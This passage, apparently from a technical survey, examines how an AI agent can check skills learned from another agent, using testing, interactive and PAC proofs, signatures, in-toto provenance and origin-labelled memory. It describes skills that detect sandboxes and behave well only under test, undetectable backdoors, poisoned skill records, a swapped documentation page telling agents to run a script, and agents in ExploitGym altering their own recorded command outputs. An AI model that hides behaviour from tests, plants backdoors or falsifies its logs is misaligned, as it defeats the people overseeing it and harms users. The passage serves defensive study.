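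The rule holds only if the test files are a random sample of the files B will handle later, the firm recognises every failure, and the skill doesn't change. Scanners may also face different skills in use than in testing, so *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) includes a test on skills from sources that were kept entirely out of training.

A backdoor can fall within the limit given by the rule of three and still do serious harm. Suppose A's script changes a balance whenever one customer's name appears, and the name appears in one file in 10,000. There is a 97% chance that none of the 300 test files contains it. The 1% limit is correct, but an attacker who can send B an invoice with that name can cause the failure at will. The firm would need to test about 30,000 random files for a 95% chance of finding the name at least once.

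A better test is to read the script, find the condition it checks for and create that condition in the sandbox, as SkillSentry does. When Li and colleagues ran skills without first reading them for clues, they caught only 8% and 4% of the malicious skills in the two collections. This method works only if somebody can find the condition in the files. If B has acquired a backdoor through distillation, the condition is somewhere in the model's parameters and there is no script to read.

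The skill must stay the same, but the delayed attacks that Ning and colleagues describe alter the stored skill during a first task that looks normal. The firm should therefore compare the skill's files with the originals after each run. Ji and colleagues suggest recording a digital fingerprint of the skill when the firm checks it and comparing the skill with that fingerprint before every use, although this would also block skills with legitimate automatic updates.

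Random testing is much better at finding an over-broad lesson. If 2% of B's files contain a split shipment, a random sample of 300 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one, and A's rule about duplicates will then delete a genuine row. An unrepresentative sample can miss the problem, so a firm that splits shipments only in December won't find it in 300 files from March. The firm should draw files from the whole year, add the awkward kinds its staff know about, and check the results for those separately. Internal signals would probably not help find an over-broad rule, because it needn't contain any instruction that competes with the user's request.

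Clean runs are the weakest evidence of safety when the skill can recognise the sandbox. A script might check for signs of a test machine and behave well when it finds them. The failure rate would then be zero in the sandbox, however many runs the firm makes, but could be 100% in real use. A skill can also include instructions for the agent to consider whether it is being tested and act accordingly. Ji and colleagues recommend more realistic and more varied sandboxes, stand-ins for outside services, and repeated runs with differently worded requests. They accept that no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every hidden behaviour.

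Some of the real malicious skills in their test stayed harmless in the sandbox without any such check, because they needed a working server, an access key or an account that the sandbox didn't have. A convincing copy of B's workplace would need working logins, services that respond and years of plausible files, and building one could cost B's firm more than writing the spreadsheet skill from scratch.

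## Proving that a lesson is correct

Besides testing A's lesson, B could ask A to prove that it is correct. Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. Suppose a customer sends B's firm one payment that covers some of the customer's 40 open invoices, without listing which. There are about a trillion possible combinations ($2^{40}$), and B may have to try a great many to find one that adds up to the payment. If A proposes a combination, B can check the total without having to trust A. However, a matching total doesn't prove that the customer meant to pay those invoices.

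For some claims, a conversation works better than a written answer. Suppose A claims that two scans of an invoice differ, but B can't see a difference. B tosses a coin to choose one of the scans, sends it to A, and asks which one it is. If the scans are identical, A can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

This is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover that it doesn't trust, and then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Here B is the verifier and A the prover. An interactive proof needs two properties:

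- **Completeness:** if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts with high probability.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can make the verifier accept, except with a small probability.

Soundness protects B equally whether its teacher, A, is hostile or mistaken, so B doesn't need to judge A's motives. But B must keep its coin tosses secret until A has answered.

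### What PAC verification promises

The two scans are fixed, but a lesson has to work on files that B hasn't received yet. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) adapts interactive proofs to this situation. The verifier can only draw random examples and has to use them to judge a rule for all future cases.

Suppose B wants a rule for pairs of rows with the same order number. Let $x$ describe a pair, and let $y$ be 1 if the second row is a genuine shipment and 0 if it is a duplicate. The pairs come from a distribution $D$, the mix that B meets in its work. The error of a rule $h$ is

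$$L_D(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[h(x)\neq y].$$

B also fixes a class $H$ of rules to compare with, and $L_D(H)$ is the lowest error that rules in the class can reach. After talking to A, B either accepts a rule $h$ or rejects. The protocol is a PAC verification of $H$ if, for every $D$ and any chosen $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$,

$$\text{with an honest prover:}\quad \Pr\big[B \text{ accepts an } h \text{ with } L_D(h)\le L_D(H)+\varepsilon\big]\ge 1-\delta,$$

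$$\text{with any prover:}\quad \Pr\big[B \text{ accepts an } h \text{ with } L_D(h)> L_D(H)+\varepsilon\big]\le \delta.$$

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", where $\delta$ sets the required probability and $\varepsilon$ the required accuracy. A dishonest prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier and the honest prover must both be efficient.

Part of this is easy. To estimate the error of one given rule to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, B needs about

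$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random examples with correct labels. For $\varepsilon=\delta=0.05$ that is 738, however complicated the rule is and however A found it. A must not know the examples when it chooses the rule, or it could fit the rule to them.

Suppose B measures an error of 15%. This could be the lowest error that any rule in $H$ achieves on messy records, or another rule might get 2%. To rule out the second possibility, B needs a lower bound on the errors of all the rules in $H$, including those nobody has tried, and getting this bound is the hard part of PAC verification.

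B doesn't always need the full guarantee. If B already knows that the class contains a nearly perfect rule, measuring the error of A's rule is enough (Goldwasser et al.). B can also decide in advance to accept any rule with an error rate below 3%, even if 1% was possible. The full guarantee matters when B is paying for the best available lesson, or when A might gain by keeping a good rule for itself and handing over a mediocre one.

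### A proof that no cut-off does much better

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a very simple class of rules, each with one cut-off $t$. In the example, a rule treats the second row as a genuine shipment if staff entered it at least $t$ days after the first, and as a duplicate otherwise.

Suppose A's cut-off has an error of 12%. A sends it with two numbers, 3 and 10, and makes two claims about B's pairs:

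- 6% of them are genuine shipments less than 3 days apart.
- 6% are duplicates at least 10 days apart.

If both claims are true, every cut-off has an error of at least 6%, because a cut-off of 3 days or more gets the whole first group wrong and a lower one gets the whole second group wrong. B can check the claims by counting both groups in its own examples. Goldwasser and colleagues call such a pair of numbers a certificate of loss.

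The certificate is only approximate. When the best cut-off has error $\ell$, there is provably a certificate that every cut-off has error at least $\ell/2$, but there may not be a stronger one. B therefore gets a weaker guarantee, that the rule's error is at most $2L_D(H)+\varepsilon$, where $L_D(H)$ is the best possible error. In the example, B learns that the best possible error is between 6% and 12%.

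With one cut-off, B saves nothing, because it could find a good cut-off by itself from about as many examples. The saving comes when the rule has many cut-offs, such as a separate one for each of $d$ customers:

1. A sends its rule and, for each customer, a certificate with the claimed share of each group. The certificates together claim that no rule has an error below $\ell$.
2. B estimates the error of A's rule and rejects if it is clearly above $2\ell$.
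3. B sorts its examples into $2d+1$ groups, two for each customer and one for everything else.
4. B tests whether the examples fit A's whole list of claimed shares, and rejects if they are far from it.

Step 4 uses an identity test, which needs only about $\sqrt d$ examples because it doesn't measure each share separately. A standard method is to count coincidences, which are pairs of examples in the same group. Four hundred examples form 79,800 pairs. If there were 10,000 equally common groups, B would expect about 8 coincidences. If half of those groups were empty, B would expect about 16. B can notice the difference even though it has never seen most of the groups.

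Other protocols need A and B to exchange messages. Suppose B wants A to label pairs that B's bookkeeper hasn't checked. B sends 20 at a time, including one pair whose label it secretly knows. If A lies about one label in each round, B catches A with probability 1/20 per round, or about 95% over 60 rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea for a broad class of rules that includes decision trees. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extends it to further classes. For rules that depend on only $k$ of a table's $n$ yes-or-no columns, the number of examples the paper's verifier needs doesn't grow with $n$.

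That would be useful for wide spreadsheets, but the guarantee assumes that all combinations of column values are equally common, which is hardly ever true of business records. The hidden question must also look like the others, because if A could recognise the pairs the bookkeeper had checked, it could answer those correctly and lie about the rest.

### How many examples the verifier needs

How hard it is to prove that no rule in the class is much better depends on how flexible the class is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number $d$ for which some set of $d$ inputs can receive every one of the $2^d$ possible labellings from rules in the class. A single cut-off has VC dimension 1. It can label any one pair of rows either way, but it can't label a pair 2 days apart as genuine and a pair 5 days apart as a duplicate. Separate cut-offs for $d$ customers have VC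 dimension $d$. Learning a near-best rule without a teacher takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

Mutreja and Shafer (2023) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that a verifier needs at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ examples for its guarantee to hold for every distribution. Their argument uses $d$ inputs that the class can label in every way. In one case the correct labels are coin tosses, so every rule is wrong half the time. In the other the labels are slightly biased towards a pattern, and some rule has an error of $1/2-\varepsilon$. A verifier must distinguish the two cases to know whether a rule that is wrong half the time is the best available, and distinguishing them takes that many examples.

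Mutreja and Shafer also found a protocol that nearly reaches this limit for unions of intervals, which are rules that answer "yes" when a number falls in one of several ranges. It needs on the order of $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ examples, and its guarantee doesn't include the factor of 2.

In July 2026, Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, brought this down to $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$, which matches the lower limit. They did so by linking verification to distribution testing. The prover sends a complete description $D'$ of the distribution along with its best rule. The verifier then doesn't need to confirm that $D'$ is accurate in every respect. It only tests whether any rule in the class has a noticeably different error on $D'$ than on the verifier's own examples:

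$$\sup_{f\in H}\big|L_{D'}(f)-L_D(f)\big|\le \varepsilon/2 .$$

If this holds, the best rule on $D'$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on $D$. The verifier can compute the best rule on $D'$ without further examples. Bun and colleagues also give a protocol for unions of $k$ rectangles, where the number of examples the verifier needs grows as $k^{6/7}$ times a power of $\log k$. For two-dimensional rectangles and $k=10{,}000$, the logarithmic factor outweighs the benefit of the smaller exponent.

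For some classes of rules, a teacher barely helps. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every rule labels exactly half of the possible inputs 0, and consider cases where the correct label is always 1. The best rule is then the one whose mistakes fall on inputs that rarely occur. To confirm that A has found it, B must learn how common the inputs are, which takes about as many examples as learning the rule would.

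The next table applies the formulas to $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$. Every row except the first omits constants and logarithms, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Task | Formula | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the error of one rule ($\delta=0.05$) | $\ln(2/\delta)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ | 738 |
| Verify a near-best rule, lower limit for any class | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ | 40,000 |
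| Verify unions of intervals, Bun and colleagues | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^2$ | 40,000 |
| Verify unions of intervals, Mutreja and Shafer | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^{2.5}$ | 179,000 |
| Learn a near-best rule without a teacher | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 million |
| Verify many cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues | $\sqrt d/\varepsilon^6$ | 6.4 billion |

At this accuracy, B therefore needs far more examples for the protocol with a cut-off for each customer than for learning. The protocol becomes worthwhile only when $d$ is in the tens of billions, though Goldwasser and colleagues believe that a better identity test would replace $\varepsilon^6$ with $\varepsilon^2$. A bookkeeper who checks 200 examples a day would need 200 working days to check even 40,000, but less than four to check 738.

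The honest teacher needs even more examples. In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol, the prover needs on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^4$, which here comes to 16 trillion. Bun and colleagues instead assume that the honest prover already knows the distribution exactly, though they suspect that an efficient prover would be enough for the example problems they study. These results establish that checking can take fewer resources than learning, but B could not use the current protocols on a class this large.

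Gur and colleagues show that on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labelled examples, or about 20 here, are enough for any class under two assumptions: the honest prover has unlimited computing power, and the correct label always follows from the input. Mutreja and Shafer's lower limit also covers distributions where the same input can have either label. Neither assumption holds for B, because it has no teacher with unlimited computing power, and two rows that look alike may be a duplicate in one case and a split shipment in another.

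### A certificate for many learners

In an interactive proof, A has to be available whenever a learner wants to check its rule, and may have to repeat a lot of work for each learner. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) lets A publish a result once, with a certificate that any learner can check on its own data.

The method applies to algorithms that learn by asking for averages, such as the share of repeated order numbers that have different dates. The algorithm chooses each question based on earlier answers, so later questions can fit accidents in the data that produced those answers. This raises the number of examples the learner needs to the order of $\sqrt k/\tau^2$, for $k$ questions and a tolerance $\tau$ for each answer.

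The certificate is the list of answers. B runs the algorithm again, feeding it A's answers instead of data, and so finds out which questions it asked. B then checks all the answers on its own examples. Since A fixed them before B drew those examples, the questions can't adapt to B's data, and B can estimate every answer to within $\tau$ from about

$$n=\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\tau^2}$$

examples. For 10,000 questions and $\tau=\delta=0.05$ that is 2,580, only three and a half times as many as for a single question.

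If B accepts, the result is valid for B's own distribution, even if A learned from a different one. Ngo and Kim call this universal soundness. Unlike a signature, it can expose planted practice files. If those files left out one supplier's invoices, A's honest answers would differ from the averages in B's files, and B would reject the result if a difference exceeded the tolerance $\tau$. B would not detect planted files that shift every average by less than $\tau$.

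The certificate guarantees only that the result is as good as the one the algorithm would have produced on B's data. If the algorithm tends to find poor rules, B will accept a poor rule. Ngo and Kim's guarantee that B will accept an honest result holds only if A's and B's distributions are the same, so B may also reject a lesson that would have worked. B needs fewer examples but saves no computing time, because it has to rerun the algorithm.

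Proving that a rule is close to the best in a class is much harder this way. Ngo and Kim show that a verifier using only averages needs at least about $2^{\sqrt d}$ questions, or $2^{100}$ for $d=10{,}000$, ignoring constants.

A's and B's firms may also want to keep their records private from each other. Ngo and Kim's verifier can check a certificate under differential privacy without needing many more examples. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (2026) includes protocols that reveal nothing to the verifier except that the claim is true, but they protect the prover only if the verifier follows them. The paper also suggests that cryptographic certificates could reduce the number of examples the verifier needs, but leaves open by how much.

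### Proofs about programs and single answers

Everything so far concerns averages over a distribution. For a script, B might get a proof that covers every possible file. George Necula described how in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997):

1. B's firm publishes a safety policy, such as "the script writes only to a new file and opens no network connection".
2. A sends the script with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
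3. A small program on B's side works out from the script what the proof has to show, and then checks the proof line by line.
4. B runs the script only if the proof is valid.

B can check the proof mechanically, even though finding it may be hard, so B doesn't have to trust A or the channel that delivered the script. If someone changes the script on the way, the check fails unless the changed script also obeys the policy. The proof covers all inputs, so it also rules out a backdoor that sends out data only when one customer's name appears.

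The guarantee covers only the policy, and Necula was mainly concerned with basic rules, such as which parts of memory a program may use. A script can obey the policy above and still leave genuine orders out of the new file. To rule that out, the firm would need a formal definition of a genuine order, and with that definition it would have little need for A's lesson. Proof-carrying code also doesn't apply to the instructions in SKILL.md, where Liu and colleagues found most of the harmful elements, because nobody can deduce exactly what B's model will do after reading English text.

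In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) train a model to prove each of its answers to a fixed checking algorithm. They demonstrate this with the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model answers 21 for 252 and 105, and adds that $21 = 5\cdot105-2\cdot252$. B checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation is correct. Any number that divides both 252 and 105 must then also divide 21, so no common divisor is larger than 21.

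Soundness here comes from the checking algorithm and holds for every input, even if the model is malicious. Training affects only how often the model gives a correct answer with a valid proof. This method would suit the payment and the 40 invoices well, but it needs an algorithm that can recognise a correct answer. No such algorithm exists for deciding whether two rows record one order or two, because the answer depends on what happened in the warehouse.

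Researchers have tried to train a verifier for cases where nobody can write the checking algorithm. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies a trusted but limited model that learns to question stronger, untrusted ones, for example about whether a program contains an error. Training makes the method much more widely usable but weakens the guarantee, because a new prover may find an argument that misleads a verifier trained against other provers. The paper proposes combining such proofs with direct access to the models' inner workings, so the verifier could check more than their arguments.

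### Backdoors that no test can find

A rule can pass PAC verification and still contain a backdoor, because a trigger that occurs in one file in 10,000 adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the average error, far below any practical $\varepsilon$. B might try to find the backdoor by more clever testing or by examining the model.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be impossible to detect a backdoor by testing a model. Whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor and keep a secret key that lets them get the output they want by slightly changing almost any input. Someone who lacks the key and can only query the model cannot find, in a practical amount of time, even one input on which it differs from the clean version.

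The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does most internet security. The trigger works like a signature. Only the holder of the key can produce one, but the model can recognise it. A tester who found a triggering input would in effect have forged a signature.

This first construction hides the backdoor from tests of the model's behaviour, but someone who could read the model's program might notice the part that recognises signatures. A second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data. It applies to a particular, fairly simple training method and relies on a stronger assumption, that no practical algorithm can find a certain kind of hidden pattern in noisy data. The paper doesn't show that someone could hide a backdoor equally well in a language model, but it does show that, as long as the signatures are secure,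 no general method can certify arbitrary models as free of backdoors from their behaviour alone.

B may not need to find a backdoor to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) made this reply in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. The simplest case is a model $f$ that should compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a row, such as the total of an invoice. B doesn't ask for $f(x)$ directly. It picks random numbers $r$, asks for two other values and subtracts:

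$$f(x+r)-f(r)=f(x).$$

If $x$ contains a trigger, $x+r$ almost certainly doesn't. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs and $x+r$ looks like a random input. Then each subtraction gives the right answer at least 98% of the time, and B can repeat it with new random numbers and take the median. With ordinary numbers, $x+r$ isn't distributed exactly like $r$, and part of the paper deals with this difference.

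The paper extends the idea to polynomials. It also gives a method for building a new model from the old one's answers, which works if the correct answers are close to a combination of a few simple patterns. Neither method requires access to the model's parameters, and both work even against undetectable backdoors. Both depend on the structure of the correct answers, which an attacker can't change by altering the model.

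But B has to know that the correct answers have such a structure. B knows this for invoice totals, but it could probably calculate those without A's model. For a model that reads customers' emails and decides what to do, nobody knows of a structure that would let B replace one question with two random ones. Backdoor removal is therefore an answer to the 2022 result for some mathematical tasks, but so far not for the lessons that language-model agents exchange.

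### If the learner's own examples are corrupted

PAC verification protects B from A, but B's examples could be corrupted as well. Suppose an adversary supplies a share $\eta$ of them, so that B draws from a distribution $D'$ instead of $D$. The error of any rule then changes by at most $\eta$. If a rule is within $\varepsilon$ of the best on $D'$,

$$L_D(h)\le L_{D'}(h)+\eta\le L_{D'}(H)+\varepsilon+\eta\le L_D(H)+\varepsilon+2\eta .$$

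With $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ both at 5%, B's rule could be 15 percentage points worse than the best one instead of 5. If the adversary controls all of B's examples, the guarantee still holds for $D'$ but doesn't cover B's real work.

A little corruption can also make B reject a good lesson. Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantee that B will accept an honest certificate for many cut-offs holds only if the certificate is almost perfectly accurate. For $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the claimed shares must differ from the true ones by less than a billionth in total. The hidden questions can also fail an honest teacher. If someone has changed the label that B believes to be correct, B will mark A's true answer as wrong.

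The methods differ in how far they depend on B's examples:

| Method | What it covers | If an adversary controls B's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a rule's error | The average over B's examples | The guarantee fails |
| PAC verification and published certificates | A comparison with the best rule, or with an algorithm's result, on B's examples | The guarantee fails |
| Proof-carrying code | Every input, for the stated policy | The guarantee survives |
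| Self-proving models | Every answer that passes the check | The guarantee survives, but the question may contain false data |
| Neural interactive proofs | Cases and provers like those in training | It depends on whether the training examples were sound |
| Backdoor removal | Tasks with a known mathematical structure | The method still works on a mostly correct model, but B can't confirm that the model is one |

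A cryptographic proof that A carried out its training as promised would also remain valid when examples are corrupted. But as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, such a proof can't show that A used skewed data, and correct training can still produce a poor model. The proofs that remain valid despite corrupted examples are about programs and calculations, while most of what B wants to learn from A is about the world.

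A second, honest teacher can't fully replace good examples. *Refereed Learning* (2025) studies a verifier that chooses between two rules with the help of two competing provers. A dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the worse rule were correct. The verifier can't refute the dishonest prover until it draws a labelled example on which the two rules differ. If an adversary keeps all such examples away from B, the honest teacher may be unable to convince B.

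A and B may also rely on the same compromised source. Suppose both firms download exchange rates from one service, and someone has altered its rate for the dollar. A learns to convert invoices at the false rate and gives B an honest certificate for this rule. B checks the certificate against examples whose supposedly correct amounts come from the same service, so it passes. Universal soundness doesn't help, because the rule is valid for the distribution B draws from.

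B would notice the error if even a few of its examples came from bank statements instead. The firm should therefore keep some examples whose labels come from a separate source, and store them where neither A nor B's agent can change them. How many it needs depends on the claim being checked. With 30 examples, B could detect a wrong dollar rate that affects every invoice, but it couldn't establish that A's rule is within five percentage points of the best.

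## Recording a lesson's origin and limiting its authority

B's check missed the false dollar rate because A's rule and B's examples relied on the same service. If A had listed its sources, B's firm could have noticed the overlap. A lesson's provenance is the record of who produced it, from what evidence and by which steps. B's firm might rely on provenance for any of four claims, each of which needs its own kind of support:

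| Claim | What B can check |
|---|---|
| A's firm published this skill. | A digital signature |
| Nobody has changed the text since. | The same signature, or a content hash |
| These steps produced the skill. | A signed record of each step |
| This evidence supports the skill. | The evidence itself, which B has to examine and test |

### What a signature establishes

A content hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character hash. Changing one comma in SKILL.md gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. To sign a skill, A's firm applies a secret key to its hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file.

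B still has to know that the public key belongs to A's firm. Sigstore, a service for signing ordinary software, ties short-lived keys to publishers' existing accounts and records each signature in a public log. But *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that the log shows who signed a file but not which registry distributed it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (March 2026) still listed a similar system for skills as future work.

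A signature supports only the first two claims in the table. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) note that a valid signature doesn't show that the signer included every relevant fact or that the signed claims are true. If A's firm signs the statement "tested on 500 spreadsheets", B learns who made the claim but not whether anyone ran the tests. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) compares trusting a skill because it is signed to assuming that a signed program contains no malware.

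### Pinning, and what it misses

Version pinning means B keeps using one chosen version of a skill instead of always taking the latest. *SoK* explains that this stops a compromised update from spreading automatically to everyone who uses the skill. Pinning to a hash is safer than pinning to a version number, because a registry could replace the file without changing its version number. But B also misses genuine repairs until its firm reviews and accepts a new version.

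Pinning would have protected earlier users of the copied skills on skills.sh, because the attackers changed the skills themselves. It would not have helped in a June 2026 test by the security firm AIR (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR wrote a skill that supposedly built web pages with a Google design tool. The skill contained no setup instructions and instructed the agent to follow the documentation on a website that AIR controlled.

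At first the link led to the tool's genuine documentation, and the skill passed every scanner AIR tried. AIR got the skill into a GitHub collection with about 36,000 stars (a measure of popularity) and advertised it on Instagram. After people installed it, AIR replaced the linked page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a real attacker could have used the same access to read files.

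AIR says the fake skill reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and the firm was launching its own skill marketplace. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also attributes the figure only to AIR. There is stronger evidence that the method works, because the security company Trail of Bits had got past several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

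A hash of AIR's skill would have been the same before and after the attack, because the changed text was never part of the skill. B's firm could save a copy of the linked page in the skill's folder and pin that too, or record the page's hash and stop the agent when the page changes. The hash check would catch AIR's swap, but it would also stop the agent whenever somebody corrected a spelling mistake in the documentation. Some sources can't be pinned because they have to change, such as the daily exchange rate needed by a skill that converts invoices.

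### A signed record of each step

A hash shows that a skill is unchanged since somebody calculated it, but an attacker may have interfered earlier. For example, attackers once redirected people who were downloading the Linux Mint operating system to a modified copy, although every package in it carried a signature. Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues (2019), in *in-toto*, designed a way to check the whole chain of production. Applied to A's skill, it would work like this:

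1. A's firm writes and signs a plan with three steps: collect trajectories, extract the skill and test it. The plan names the key that must sign each step, says which files may pass from one step to the next and has an expiry date.
2. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the command, the hashes of the files that went in and the hashes of the files that came out.
3. B's software checks that the plan is genuine and current, that the right party signed each step, and that the files leaving one step have the same hashes as those entering the next.

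If someone replaces a trajectory between collection and extraction, the hashes no longer match and B rejects the skill. If someone skips the test, its record is missing. Torres-Arias and colleagues examined 30 past attacks on software and estimate that three real in-toto setups could have dealt with 83% to 100% of them.

This scheme suits ordinary software better than skill extraction. For a sensitive step, a plan can require several parties to do the same work and report the same result. Two computers can often build identical programs from the same code, but a language model usually words a skill a little differently each time, so the hashes would differ even if everyone were honest.

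The records are also unreliable if the agent being recorded can alter them. Kainan and Hershman want to keep the software that logs an agent's work, and the key that signs the log, out of the agent's reach. The agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym test altered the recorded output of some of their own commands. If OpenAI had signed those transcripts afterwards, they would have had valid signatures but still contained false outputs.

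### Why authentic provenance can be untrustworthy

in-toto supports the third claim, that certain steps produced the skill. It is tempting to infer the fourth, that the evidence supports the skill, but an honest extractor can break that inference:

1. An honest extractor correctly records and signs what went in, what it did and what came out.
2. Hostile records arrive through the same upload as everybody else's, and the extractor treats them in the same way.
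3. So the provenance of a poisoned skill can be as complete and correct as that of a sound one.
4. So B can't tell the two apart by checking that the provenance is authentic.

PoisonedEvolution comes close to demonstrating that a harmful lesson can pass in-toto's checks. Chen and colleagues got harmful behaviour into SkillClaw's skills by contributing a few records, without changing SkillClaw's instructions or code. In their trials, in-toto would have confirmed that the right party had run the right step on the right files. According to the *in-toto security self-assessment* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's security group (CNCF TAG Security), in-toto deliberately doesn't prescribe how anyone should carry out a step or how secure each step should be. A plan can therefore accept records from strangers and still be valid.

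Authenticity is not enough, but B can still learn from what the provenance contains. If a rule about sending files to an outside address appears in only three records, all from one new account, B's firm has good reason to reject it. The firm could not see this pattern in the finished skill. Chen and colleagues piloted a defence of this kind, which required a lesson's support to come from diverse sources. It works only if the sources really are separate parties.

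Provenance helps less against SkillPoison, where the attacker chose among genuine successes. A signed list shows which fifteen trajectories the extractor used. To see that somebody had left out every split shipment, B would also need a list of the trajectories the extractor didn't use.

### Withdrawing what came from a bad record

Provenance is most useful after somebody discovers a mistake. Deleting a bad record isn't enough, since most of SkillJack's successful attacks through extracted skills still worked after the source records were gone. The service has to find every skill that the record influenced. Suppose it holds three records and two skills:

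| Item | Origin |
|---|---|
| Record 1 | A cleans its March files without a skill. |
| Record 2 | Another firm's agent cleans its March files without a skill. |
| Duplicates skill | The service extracts it from records 1 and 2. |
| Record 3 | B cleans its April files with the duplicates skill. |
| Month-end skill | The service extracts it from record 3. |

A's firm discovers that somebody planted false files in its March folder, so record 1 is bad. The service follows the link from record 1 to the duplicates skill and withdraws that skill. If the service has stored only the records behind each skill, the search ends there, because the month-end skill came from record 3 alone. But B was following the duplicates skill when it produced record 3, so both that record and the month-end skill may treat wrongly deleted rows as correct work.

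The service therefore needs links from records to the skills extracted from them, and from skills to the records that agents made while using them. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes listing the skills and versions used in each run. With such a list, the service can trace record 1 to the duplicates skill, then to record 3 and the month-end skill. It can extract a new duplicates skill from record 2, ask B to repeat the April job with it, and extract the month-end skill again. If only record 3 were bad, the service could keep the duplicates skill.

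In a service like SkillClaw, each day's sessions feed the next update, so after a few weeks one bad record may have influenced nearly every skill in its group, if only slightly. This search could then flag almost all of them. The service could go back to the version before the bad record and lose everything the agents had learned since, or it could test the suspect skills and risk keeping some faulty ones.

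Withdrawing a signer is easier. With in-toto, the owner publishes a new plan without that signer's key, which invalidates everything the signer signed. This suits a dishonest contributor better than an honest one whose files somebody tampered with, because it would invalidate A's good records along with record 1. B's software also has to check for the new plan after installation, or B will keep using its old copy.

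Kainan and Hershman describe how a firm could trace a compromised tool or model to the sessions that used it and to those sessions' results. They don't report such a system in operation, and the per-run list in *Harnessing Agent Skills* is also a proposal. Neither would restore rows that B had already deleted. If B's firm had trained its model on record 1, it could use the links to find which model to retrain but not which parameters to change.

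### Letting a lesson inform without letting it authorise

Because some bad lessons will get through, B's firm can also limit what lessons authorize B to do. A lesson can give B information without giving it permission to act. For example, if A's skill lists a new bank account for a supplier, B may mention this to its user but shouldn't pay money into the account based on the skill alone.

In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) bases the authority of each item in an agent's memory on its origin. Software outside the language model labels each item by the channel it arrived through. Items from the user or a trusted tool can authorise actions, the agent's own notes can inform the agent but not authorise actions, and outside content such as a web page has no authority.

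Attackers have three ways to hide where such content came from. They can get the agent to summarise a web page, so that the summary looks like the agent's own note. They can put content into a trusted tool, which then repeats it. Or they can plant the same claim in several places, so that it seems well supported. In Louck's system, anything that comes from untrusted content stays untrusted, including summaries and the output of tools that received it. Repetition by untrusted sources doesn't count as support.

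Before a payment or another action with serious consequences, the software looks at the value that matters, such as the account number. If untrusted content suggested it, the software blocks the payment unless one of two conditions holds:

- At least two independent trusted sources confirm the value. The company's supplier register and the bank would count, but two services from the same vendor would not.
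- The user approves this particular payment. The approval works once and becomes invalid if the account or amount changes.

Louck described the system in a formal language and used a program to check every situation that could arise with three stored items and up to two sessions. In all 3,270, no untrusted item caused a serious action without meeting one of the two conditions. When the software instead judged items by their content or by links that an attacker could break, the program found an attack in which an agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. Louck extended the first result to any number of items and sessions with a further automatic check and an argument by hand.

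The rule for allowing an action is nearly the same as the property Louck wanted to prove, so the proof mainly rules out indirect ways around the rule. The proof also assumes that the labels are correct. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the software will label the attacker's content as trusted.

Louck tested the system with eight models. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of attacks that succeeded. The last two show how often the agent could carry out a legitimate action without asking the user.

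| Defence | Direct attack | Attack with hidden origin | Action that trusted sources confirm | Action that none confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Judging content | 0 | 68 | 100 | 100 |
| Following links to the source | 0 | 47 | 100 | 0 |
| Labels by origin | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Louck's system also blocked all 1,152 attempts with four attacks from other papers, which succeeded 38% of the time without a defence. A fixed rule with correct labels should produce such results. They show that the software applies the rule properly, but are little evidence of how often real workplaces would label content wrongly. When Louck simulated two independent trusted sources that both vouched for the attacker's value, attacks succeeded 67% of the time. Requiring three sources stopped them again.

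The last column shows the drawback of this protection. If no trusted source confirms a legitimate action, B has to ask its user every time. Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources are available in ordinary work. In a related test, the share of useful tasks the agents completed fell from 96% to 77% when trusted sources could no longer provide confirmation.

The rule also doesn't stop a bad lesson from influencing B's answers. It doesn't cover memory that several agents share either, so B's own software would have to label everything A sends as untrusted.

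### CaMeL

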